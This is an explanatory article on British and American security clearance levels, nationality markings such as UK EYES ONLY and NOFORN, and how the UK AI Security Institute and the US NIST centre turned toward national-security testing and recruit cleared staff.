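# Security clearances and national-security work in government AI institutes

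## What is a security clearance, and why would an AI institute need cleared staff?

A security clearance is an official decision that a person may see secret government information up to a stated level. Officials make this decision after vetting, the usual British word for background checks on someone's identity, record, finances and associations. Soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers have worked under such rules for decades, but few machine-learning researchers had encountered them until the British and American governments each set up an institute to test advanced AI systems and began hiring researchers. Some of the tests involve weapons and cyberattacks, subjects on which governments keep secrets, so rules on clearance, citizenship and residence help determine who can join an institute and what work they can do there.

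Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Its staff test highly capable AI models for serious risks, in several cases before the developer releases them. According to AISI's *Careers* page, it began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became an institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

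Its American counterpart sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced (NIST, 2025) that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The 2025 renamings in London and Washington both accompanied a turn towards national security. NIST's page for CAISSI lists among its tasks voluntary agreements with AI developers and "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI staff also examine foreign systems for backdoors (hidden means of access), and under the CAISI name they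 assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. NIST also lists a test that the British and American institutes ran jointly before a model's release, when both still had "Safety" in their names.

### The British levels

In Britain, the level of vetting depends on how sensitive the information is. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) sorts the information government staff create, send or receive into three tiers. Most of it is OFFICIAL, and a leak at this tier would normally do moderate damage at worst. SECRET is for material whose exposure could threaten life or seriously damage the country's security, foreign relations or financial stability. TOP SECRET is for exceptionally sensitive material, which the Cabinet Office assumes advanced hostile states will spend years and large sums trying to obtain.

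The department responsible for a post decides what vetting the post-holder needs. United Kingdom Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, then carries out the national security checks, as the UK government's *Vetting explained* sets out. The four levels below come from the government's *National security vetting* guidance.

| Level | What officials check | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work in the UK, employment history, unspent criminal convictions | OFFICIAL information; SECRET only exceptionally, under supervision and with written authorisation |
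| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | BPSS, a security questionnaire, the employer's records, all convictions including spent ones, and the records of the Security Service (MI5) | Posts close to public figures at risk of attack, material of value to terrorists, unescorted entry to certain sites |
| Security Check (SC) | The CTC checks, plus credit and financial history | Frequent, uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET |
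| Developed Vetting (DV) | The SC checks, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET; any TOP SECRET material under a codeword |

(A spent conviction is an old one that British law lets a person leave unmentioned for most purposes. A codeword is a single word that gives extra cover to one asset or event.)

Every civil servant, contractor and member of the armed forces with any access to government assets goes through BPSS, which people often call a clearance although it isn't one. CTC is a clearance, but it screens for terrorism risks and does not by itself give access to SECRET files. Someone who will work with such files regularly needs SC.

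Applicants face much closer scrutiny for DV than for SC. SC candidates are interviewed only exceptionally, while DV candidates have a long interview about their lives and officials examine their assets, debts, income and spending, including any shared with a partner. The Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)* page explains that officers ask personal questions to find out whether anyone could use the answers against the recruit. The government has an enhanced SC, which includes an interview, for a few posts that fall between the two levels, such as those involving SECRET codeword material. Departments must review an SC clearance after ten years in most cases and a DV clearance after seven.

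### The American levels

The US government also grades information by the harm its disclosure would do, and names its clearances after the grades. According to *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, disclosing Confidential information would damage national security, disclosing Secret information would cause "serious damage", and disclosing Top Secret information would cause "exceptionally grave damage".

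Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a category of material, not a separate clearance level. It concerns intelligence sources and methods, usually at Top Secret level, and agencies apply stricter standards to people who want access to it. In a job advert, "TS/SCI" means a Top Secret clearance and eligibility for SCI.

The Energy Department, which is responsible for the US nuclear weapons laboratories, calls its clearances "access authorizations" and issues two kinds, L and Q. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, L corresponds to Confidential and Secret, while Q corresponds to Top Secret and requires the same investigation. L and Q also give access to Restricted Data, a special class of information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material. The department treats Restricted Data as more sensitive than other secrets at the same level, so a file of Secret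 Restricted Data requires a Q, while an ordinary Secret file requires only a Secret clearance. In principle, one agency must accept another's clearance. But the owner of SCI can still add conditions, and the department lists two common ones, passing a polygraph (lie-detector) examination and having no foreign-born relatives.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95 per cent of the background investigations. For a Confidential or Secret clearance, investigators search national and local agency records and the candidate's credit history, according to DCSA's *FAQs* for contractors. Top Secret and SCI require a more extensive investigation, which includes record checks on a spouse or live-in partner. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet, describes a reform that will reduce five tiers of investigation to three over several years. Secret and L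 will be in the moderate tier, and Top Secret, SCI and Q will be in the high tier.

The steps are similar at every clearance level. The employer makes a conditional offer, and the candidate fills in a questionnaire on past homes, jobs, foreign travel and close associates. Investigators verify the answers, and a separate adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. Only a sponsoring agency can start the process, so researchers from universities or from companies without classified contracts usually arrive without a clearance.

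### Five conditions that people confuse

In everyday talk, "getting clearance" covers at least five separate conditions. The clearance itself only makes a person eligible for access. To open a particular file, British and American rules also require a need to know, meaning that the person's own duties require the information. US agencies clear some people for sensitive posts but show them nothing classified until their work requires it, and they must sign a nondisclosure agreement before seeing any classified material.

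The two countries differ most on citizenship. Under a 1995 US executive order, only American citizens can normally hold a clearance. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency may give limited access to a foreigner with special expertise in "compelling" circumstances, but only if investigators can examine the previous ten years of that person's life. DCSA calls this permission a Limited Access Authorization and describes it as rare. The British government's list of checks for SC and DV contains no citizenship test. British vetters consider nationality as one risk among several, paying most attention to ties to countries with which the UK has difficult relations. Particular posts can also have their own nationality rules.

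Length of residence matters because investigators need records to check. British police, credit and security records will contain almost nothing about someone who arrived a few months ago, and a lack of records doesn't show that the person has a clean history. The Welsh Youth Parliament's recruitment notice *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) says that short residence is not necessarily a bar, but the checks must produce enough information to support a decision. AISI tells applicants that CTC and SC usually require two or more years of recent UK residence, and DV ten or more. A foreign national who has lived in the UK since childhood can therefore meet the residence requirement when a British citizen who grew up abroad does not.

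The last condition, suitability for government employment, applies to nearly all government employees. In Britain, BPSS tests it. The UK government's standard (2024) distinguishes BPSS from national security vetting, which assesses fitness to hold a clearance. American agencies make a suitability decision about conduct and honesty, and usually another about whether to issue a pass for buildings and computers. Neither decision gives access to secrets. The US Office of Personnel Management answers no in *Does every federal employee have a security clearance?* RAND, an American research organisation, points out that employers often call any vetting a "background check" and that people go through it without learning its official name, which explains part of the confusion.

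A person can meet several of the conditions for access to a document and still not be allowed to read it. In a hypothetical case, an Australian engineer has lived in London for twelve years, long enough to meet the residence requirement. She has passed BPSS, so she is suitable for employment, and she holds SC. Her current project gives her a need to know what is in a certain SECRET report. However, the report is marked UK EYES ONLY, and because she is not British, she may not read it unless whoever created it agrees.

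### Markings that go by nationality

UK EYES ONLY is a national caveat, a marking that British officials may add to SECRET or TOP SECRET material to limit it to people of named nationalities. Nobody may send such material to a foreign government or international organisation, or show it to a foreigner in the UK or overseas, without the creator's consent. In the Cabinet Office's words, "This is not a matter of security clearance but one of nationality only." Wider versions include UK/US EYES ONLY, which also allows access for Americans, and FIVE EYES ONLY, which allows access for nationals of the intelligence alliance of Britain, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The engineer in the example could have read the same report if it had been marked FIVE EYES ONLY.

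The American equivalent is NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the rule in *Application of Dissemination Controls*. No foreign government, coalition partner or other foreign entity may receive NOFORN intelligence in any form without prior consent from the agency that produced it. A less restrictive marking, REL TO, lists the countries that may receive the intelligence. According to the DoD's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)* page, permanent residents of the US count as foreigners, while a dual citizen may qualify for access if one citizenship is American. NOFORN can also apply to some unclassified intelligence.

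A British official with DV may thus be barred from a report that a newly cleared American can read. The American agency may have no doubts about the British vetting, but it must decide which governments should learn a fact and perhaps how the US obtained it. A single sensitive paragraph can keep the whole report from an ally, because when parts of a document have different release markings, ODNI requires the whole document to carry the most protective one. Somebody must then produce a separate version before the ally can have the rest.

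### Where an AI test meets a secret

Much AI testing raises none of these problems because researchers put public questions to a model and compare its answers with public knowledge. NIST gives its centre the lead only on unclassified evaluations. But it also assigns the centre's staff to develop methods and conduct assessments with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, which hold knowledge they cannot share with uncleared colleagues.

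The clearest case for cleared staff is testing what a model knows about weapons. To learn whether a model could help someone build a nuclear device, testers need questions and a person who can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. If the right answer is Restricted Data, the answer key is classified, and so is any comment confirming that the model got a particular step right, so the grader needs a clearance. SECRET material also belongs on secure networks with dedicated hardware, so a tester cannot type a SECRET question into a model that runs on a company's ordinary servers. The model, or a copy of it, has to be brought into a classified environment, which means rooms, computers and networks that the government has approved for such work.

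In cybersecurity, the secret information is often about people, such as which tools a hostile group uses and where that group gets stuck. A test of whether a model would help real attackers is more informative if its designers know these things. Intelligence agencies may have learned them from an informant or an intercepted message. A test built closely on that knowledge could reveal to the group that someone is watching and point to the source, the kind of exposure SCI rules exist to prevent.

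Other tests need details of the systems being defended. To find out whether a model could break into a power station's control network, testers would like a copy of a real one, with its layout and known weaknesses. Those details would be just as useful to a saboteur. The Cabinet Office lists serious damage to the security of critical national infrastructure among the harms that justify a SECRET classification.

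A test that starts with only public material can also produce results that need protection. Researchers might discover a reliable way to make a widely used model write working attack code, or a model they are testing might find an unrepaired flaw in common software. The record of that work would then serve as instructions for an attack. Results that are harmless individually can also become sensitive in combination, which is why British policy provides for extra controls on large collections of OFFICIAL data. The rules for SC allow for people in this position by covering staff who do not hold a post with SECRET access but could, directly or indirectly, do the same degree of damage. It is therefore hard for an institute to decide in advance who needs clearance, since a project that an uncleared team could properly start may produce findings that some of its members would not be allowed to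 read.

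## How did the UK and US institutes turn towards national security?

Both institutes had ties to security agencies before 2025, and British researchers were testing whether AI models could help with cyberattacks while their institute still had "Safety" in its name. When they renamed the institutes in 2025, both governments began to describe the work mainly in terms of national security. British ministers and some American supporters say that the core work stayed the same. Critics say that the institutes gave up their work on bias, rights and wider harms to society. Readers can check how far each side is right by comparing the lists of tasks that both governments published before and after the change.

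### Security officials and the British institute, 2023–24

Senior security officials advised the UK institute from its first months, when it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the taskforce named seven members of an expert advisory board (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Three held national-security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency; Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run an OpenAI team working on making language models behave as intended. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, and the vice chair, Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the Bletchley Park summit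 for the prime minister.

The Taskforce said it mixed the two groups because several risks from the most advanced AI systems touch on national security. Because the board was advisory, its membership doesn't prove that GCHQ directed any tests or supplied staff for them. The researchers came from outside government. When the Taskforce started work in June 2023, its parent department employed one specialist in frontier AI, a doctoral student who had paused his studies. Eleven weeks later the team included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations. In 2024 AISI still listed Keast-Butler and Collins as board members, so the link with the security services lasted beyond the start-up period.

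When the Taskforce became an institute in November 2023, its mandate covered security and much else. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out four areas for early testing:

- abilities that criminals or hostile groups could misuse, in fields such as cybercrime, biology and chemistry
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy
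- the strength of the safeguards that developers build into their models
- loss of control, meaning that people could no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does

The department also argued that only governments can run tests on national-security questions, because such tests require "very sensitive knowledge". It promised that the institute would draw on the expertise of the defence and security community.

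The department's definitions of "AI safety" and "AI security", both given in the same paper, make the institute's later change of name harder to interpret. The paper defined safety as preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, whether to one person or to all of humanity, and security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. By those definitions, testing whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon is safety work, and it remained so after the institute became the AI Security Institute. The new name uses "security" in its everyday sense of protection from hostile states and criminals.

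By February 2024 the staff had results in both security and social research. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described a study with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company. The company's experts divided a cyberattack into tasks and judged how well language models performed each one. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, although they had not compared novices working with and without a model. The institute's researchers also gave a series of models 101 questions about microbes. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for the 2021 models to 60 per cent for the 2023 models.

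In an experiment on bias from the same publication, researchers invented profiles of teenagers, varied their sex and their parents' occupations, and asked a model for career advice. The model suggested becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, but 13 per cent of the time when the same teenager had less affluent parents. In the second case, it usually suggested becoming a historian. The AI Safety Institute announced in its third progress report that it had appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as a research director to lead its work on social effects. His team next planned to study how AI systems affect people's psychology and beliefs.

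### How Washington divided the work in October 2024

The US institute's closest tie to the security agencies before 2025 came from a presidential order. On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI that made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing (White House, 2024). The institute was to lead unclassified tests of models before their release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", a model's ability to act without human direction. If companies cooperated, it was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days.

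Biden gave most of the classified testing to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects government networks, had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks. The Energy Department had the same deadline to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, which the White House expressly removed from the institute's remit. The department was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, use Restricted Data in the tests where necessary, and work out how to transfer companies' models to the facilities quickly and securely. It was to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

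The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to produce a joint plan for classified testing for chemical and biological weapons, which no single agency was put in charge of. Meanwhile, the Energy Department was to set up a pilot project with suitable laboratories and staff. The White House wanted the plan to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development.

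The institute was still supposed to learn from the classified work. Any agency that tested AI systems for safety had to share its results with the institute within 30 days, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. Institute staff without clearance could probably have received only an unclassified version. The institute also had to report its findings to the president at least once a year, through his national security adviser. Military and intelligence agencies still judged for themselves whether to use a particular AI system, and the institute had no part in that decision.

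Biden's memorandum also covered civil rights. The institute's unclassified tests were to address privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression, and the safety of individuals and groups, though only "as appropriate". Its guidance to companies was to cover the use of models to harass or impersonate people.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) promised that the institute would work more closely with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Energy Departments, including through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the institute convened. But every deadline mentioned above fell after Biden left office in January 2025, so the memorandum is better evidence of what his officials intended than of what the agencies did. President Donald Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

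### The British renaming, February 2025

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign-policy officials. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect the institute's focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

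The main addition was a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its first subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and ways to stop it. Earlier that month, the government had announced that it would ban the possession of AI tools optimised for making such images.

According to the press release, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, would help to assess the risks of frontier AI. The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the wider "national security community" and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity.

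Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) said that his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through a funding scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy. He justified the new focus by saying that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers made them freely available.

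Kyle kept one of the institute's older subjects, loss of control, which has little to do with spies or criminals. He cited the warning in the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by Bengio, that some risks could come "from the models themselves" rather than from people misusing them. The press release had not mentioned this risk, so anyone who read only that could have concluded that the institute was abandoning the subject.

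The government was inconsistent about how much was changing. In the press release, it called the announcement a "reset" and said that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of its approach to AI. In the same release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". His written statement of 24 February, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), has "will continue to be" in place of "will become".

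Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States renamed its own, so Kyle was not copying an American decision. Trump had been in office for more than three weeks by then, and British officials may have had his views in mind, but neither the press release nor Kyle's letter mentions American policy.

### The American renaming and the AI Action Plan, June and July 2025

Howard Lutnick's announcement on 3 June 2025 was more combative. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. Yet the testing in Biden's memorandum was voluntary, and the institute could not force a company to submit a model. Lutnick also said that the renamed institute, CAISI,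 would ensure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". In an opinion article the next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" and said that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

CAISI's task list continued much of the institute's earlier work. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements, the unclassified tests and the cooperation with security agencies, and it remained the main point of contact for AI companies. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The task list did not mention system autonomy, civil rights, bias or privacy.

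The largest additions concerned foreign competition. CAISI was to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and look for backdoors or foreign influence in them. The Commerce Department also directed CAISI to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by other governments.

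Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended actions for the whole government. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has a section on putting the US government at the forefront of evaluating national-security risks in frontier models. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an online collection of AI laws and policies, includes several national-security tasks for CAISI:

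- lead tests of frontier models for national-security risks, together with the developers and with agencies expert in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- lead assessments of adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, including searches for backdoors
- build and update national-security tests with security agencies and research institutions
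- work with the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and White House bodies to gather and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- help the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies protect American AI companies from hackers and insiders
- help to write security standards for data centres that will run AI on military and intelligence data

Biden's memorandum had left nuclear risk to the Energy Department. Under the Action Plan, CAISI leads a testing programme that covers nuclear and radiological weapons, though other agencies supply the expertise. The plan doesn't specify which agency would run the classified part, and it sets no deadline or budget for these tasks. It does recommend that CAISI, NIST and the security agencies prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers so that the government can continue to run advanced tests.

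The plan also brought back some of the research that the June list had left out. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the military, would lead a programme on understanding how models work, controlling them and making them resistant to attack, and CAISI would take part. The administration justified this research on defence grounds, arguing that commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict.

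The plan calls for CAISI, the American institute, to study political speech only in Chinese models, by examining whether they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions or censor their answers. It also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

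### The tasks before and after

The table compares the tasks each government gave its institute in the official documents described above. Staff may have spent their time differently.

| Subject | UK, 2023–24 | UK, from February 2025 | US, October 2024 | US, June and July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Not named | Not named | Energy Department leads | Not named in June; CAISI leads with other agencies in July |
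| Loss of control or autonomous behaviour | Yes | Yes, in Kyle's letter | Yes | Not named in June; research led by DARPA in July |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No longer a focus | "As appropriate" | Not named |
| Crimes other than cyberattacks | Not a separate task | Fraud, child sexual abuse | Guidance on harassment and impersonation | Not named |
| Foreign models | Not a separate task | Models from any country | Not a separate task | A central task |

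Cyber, chemical and biological testing appears in every column. Both countries dropped bias and discrimination from their institutes' mandates. The two mandates also diverged, because the British institute added work on crime and the American one added work on foreign rivals.

### Did the mandate really change?

Some of the people who helped to make the British change see it as continuity. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, said in the February press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". In the US, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Brad Carson welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on technology policy, also urged lawmakers to give CAISI enough money and authority to carry out that mission.

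Kyle, Hogarth and Carson all had reasons to stress continuity, since Kyle and Hogarth were defending their own institute and Carson wanted Congress to support CAISI. But the earlier documents support their claim of continuity in testing for weapons and cyberattacks. GCHQ's director was advising the Taskforce 17 months before the British institute was renamed, and the studies of cyberattacks and microbiology were public a year before the change. In the US, the division between unclassified tests at the institute and classified knowledge elsewhere dates from Biden's memorandum at the latest. The Commerce Department kept the institute's role in unclassified testing under its new name.

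The critics' case is strongest on bias. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one critic as "deeply concerned" that the government had "explicitly cut out" attention to bias from the institute's scope. He accepted that national security is an essential duty of government and praised the work on criminal misuse, but objected that the government had promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute and might now have no plan for them. The institute's 2023 mandate supports his objection, because it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for testing.

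Kyle answered that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, but this only partly meets the objection. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who develop remedies for bias, whereas the institute's researchers had examined the models themselves. Leading AI companies had also promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems in 2023. Kyle did not say in his letter whether anyone else in government would use such access to look for bias before a model's release.

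It is less clear how much research the institute lost. The career-advice experiment was one of its early demonstrations, and Summerfield's team had planned to move on to psychological effects before any minister proposed a new name. Kyle ruled out a focus on bias and freedom of speech, but he did not say that the institute would stop studying manipulation or people's emotional reliance on AI. The documents show that the government removed bias from the institute's priorities, but they give no staff numbers or budgets for social research before and after February 2025, and they don't show how many people had to change their work.

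The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), from a research group that studies the social effects of AI, also criticised the British institute's partnership with the defence laboratory. It argued that the partnership showed the government turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. The group considers such use dangerous in itself, partly because frontier models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. But according to Kyle's letter, the British institute's scientists work with the laboratory to assess scientific capabilities that have both civilian and military uses. That is a way of measuring risk, and it doesn't show that the institute was helping the armed forces adopt AI.

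The change affected the institute's purpose more in the United States. Under Biden's memorandum, its staff were to check the most advanced models for dangers and, where appropriate, for harm to people's rights. Lutnick kept the checks for national security dangers, dropped the reference to rights and added defending American companies against foreign regulation. Carson's phrase "core mission" is accurate if it means testing models for weapons and cyber risks, but it doesn't cover the new work on competition with China, which the Action Plan extended to include gathering intelligence on foreign projects.

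When they announced their institutes' new names, Kyle and Lutnick both gave security agencies a prominent place among the institutes' partners, but neither mentioned clearances, citizenship or residence.

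## Who can work at the UK institute?

AISI's hiring rules are looser for technical staff than for non-technical staff. AISI said on its careers page in November 2026 that it could hire people of "almost all nationalities" for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Applicants for non-technical roles, such as policy and operations, had to meet the nationality rules of the civil service. Vetting depended on the post, and some posts needed none, so AISI told applicants to check each advert.

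An American machine-learning researcher with no connection to Britain could therefore apply to test models for dangerous abilities, but could not normally apply to write policy about the results. A Canadian could apply for either job, because Canada belongs to the Commonwealth. In late November AISI listed no technical vacancies on the page, although its cyber team was still inviting people to register interest.

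### Civil service nationality rules

British law generally prohibits the civil service from employing "aliens". The term covers everyone except British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and British protected persons (a rare legal status). The prohibition goes back to the Act of Settlement of 1700, and the main exceptions are in the Aliens' Employment Act 1955. Departments must follow the rules in the Cabinet Office's *Annex A*, last updated in August 2023.

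Civil service posts are either reserved or non-reserved. Only UK nationals can hold reserved posts, with no exceptions. Irish and Commonwealth citizens and many Europeans can also hold non-reserved posts. According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment* guidance, about 75 per cent of posts are open to Commonwealth and European applicants. The Home Office tells candidates that Commonwealth citizens also need the right to work in the UK. Since Brexit, most European applicants have needed settled or pre-settled status, which protects the residence rights of Europeans who were living in the UK before 2021, and of their families.

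Reserved posts are open only to UK nationals, so a French citizen cannot take one even with SC clearance. All posts in MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ are reserved. In other departments, a minister can reserve a post only if it falls into one of a few categories and requires "special allegiance to the Crown". These categories include posts with access to intelligence that comes directly or indirectly from those three agencies, and posts with access to information whose misuse might damage national security. Some AISI posts may well fit these categories, but they are reserved only if the minister decides that the particular post needs a UK national. Departments can then add conditions, such as a minimum period of residence or a rule about the nationality of the applicant's parents.

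AISI's summary of the rules is broader than the Cabinet Office's text on indefinite leave to remain, which is permission to live in the UK without a time limit. AISI lists it as one way for non-technical applicants to qualify, but in *Annex A* the Cabinet Office accepts it only from certain Europeans who had obtained it by the end of 2020. An American with indefinite leave is still an alien under the rules. AISI may have summarised them loosely, since it also refers to "some other criteria" without listing them, but a department has to apply the Cabinet Office's version.

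### How foreign researchers get in

The aliens' certificate is the exception that best fits AISI's technical staff. A department can issue one with the consent of the prime minister, acting as Minister for the Civil Service. It can issue a certificate for a named person only if no suitably qualified UK national is available or that person has exceptional qualifications or experience. It can also issue one for a whole class of posts, but only if it cannot readily find enough qualified UK nationals.

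Each certificate lasts five years, and a minister can issue another if the conditions still apply. An employee working under a certificate has a conditional appointment, which the department may make permanent if the person becomes British.

AISI does not say on its careers page which exception it uses. Certificates are the most likely route for a researcher from the United States or China, but this is an inference from the rules. It could be checked against the list the Cabinet Office gives Parliament each year, which shows all the certificates in force and the number of people working under them. AISI also takes some people on secondment or as consultants, and the rules may affect them differently.

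Besides nationality, civil service hiring rules were an obstacle to recruiting researchers. Departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, which can be slow. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service appointments, described its solution in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because it wanted to recruit people who were used to starting work about a week after applying. DSIT, its parent department, argued that the team had to start work quickly and needed AI skills that it could not find elsewhere in government.

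The Commission can exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. For AISI, it piloted "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Selection had to include technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on how it used the approvals. The Commission later expanded the pilot, increased the number of exceptions DSIT could make, and offered the same approach to other organisations. It publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, at Pay Band 2 and above.

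A foreign researcher whom AISI hires under these exceptions to open competition must still meet the nationality rules and, if the post requires it, obtain SC. The approvals can shorten selection but not vetting, which starts only after a candidate has been chosen.

The opinion article *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the Commission's account in crediting AISI with bringing leading technical experts into government on lower pay than companies offer. The Commission explains how AISI was allowed to recruit, but does not say how many people AISI hired this way or how many offers candidates refused. The Commission had also helped design the scheme it was describing. Its account is good evidence that AISI received special treatment, but weaker evidence of how well that treatment worked.

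### What the adverts ask for

AISI's job adverts end with almost the same paragraph on security. Successful candidates must pass BPSS, the basic pre-employment check, and AISI has "a strong preference" for people who are eligible for CTC. If a job needs a higher level of clearance, AISI promises to say so in the advert.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) required Security Check (SC) clearance for three posts it advertised in the summer of 2026. *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* was for a software engineer to build the secure systems on which researchers run their tests. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* was for someone to plan and organise research on hacking and on AI systems that act without supervision. For the third post, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, AISI warned that the successful candidate might also need Developed Vetting (DV). Applicants did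 not need to hold a clearance already, because AISI would sponsor them.

AISI also published two general invitations, both titled *Expression of Interest*, for technical specialists who could not find a suitable vacancy. One was for cybersecurity experts and software engineers interested in the Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team. The other was for researchers with ideas about controlling future AI agents and investigating their misbehaviour. Neither mentioned SC or DV.

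The strictest advert is an older one, *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models*, in which the AI Safety Institute sought a scientist to lead research on specialised AI models in biology and chemistry. The post required DV, and because it was reserved, only UK nationals could apply. An undated copy survives on Jobijoba, which collects job adverts from other sites. The advert uses the institute's old name, so it probably predates the renaming of February 2025.

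| Post | Date | Vetting | UK residence normally expected | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lead, biological and chemical models | Undated, probably before February 2025 | DV | Not stated | UK nationals only |
| Programme manager, chemistry and biology | Closed 19 July 2026 | SC; possibly DV | 5 years for SC, about 10 for DV | Any may apply |
| Research engineer, security | Closed 19 July 2026 | SC | 5 years | Any may apply |
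| Programme manager, cyber and autonomous systems | Closed 30 August 2026 | SC | 5 years | Any may apply |
| Expression of interest, agent controls | August 2026 | BPSS; CTC eligibility preferred | Not stated | Any may apply |
| Expression of interest, cyber and autonomous systems | November 2026 | BPSS; CTC eligibility preferred | Not stated | Any may apply |

People of any nationality may apply to AISI, but it does not guarantee that it can hire them. In all five adverts from 2026, it wrote only that it "may be able to offer roles" to people of any nationality. For the three SC posts, the residence condition is likely to exclude more foreign applicants than the nationality condition. A researcher who had just arrived in the UK on a visa sponsored by AISI could not normally take any of these three posts.

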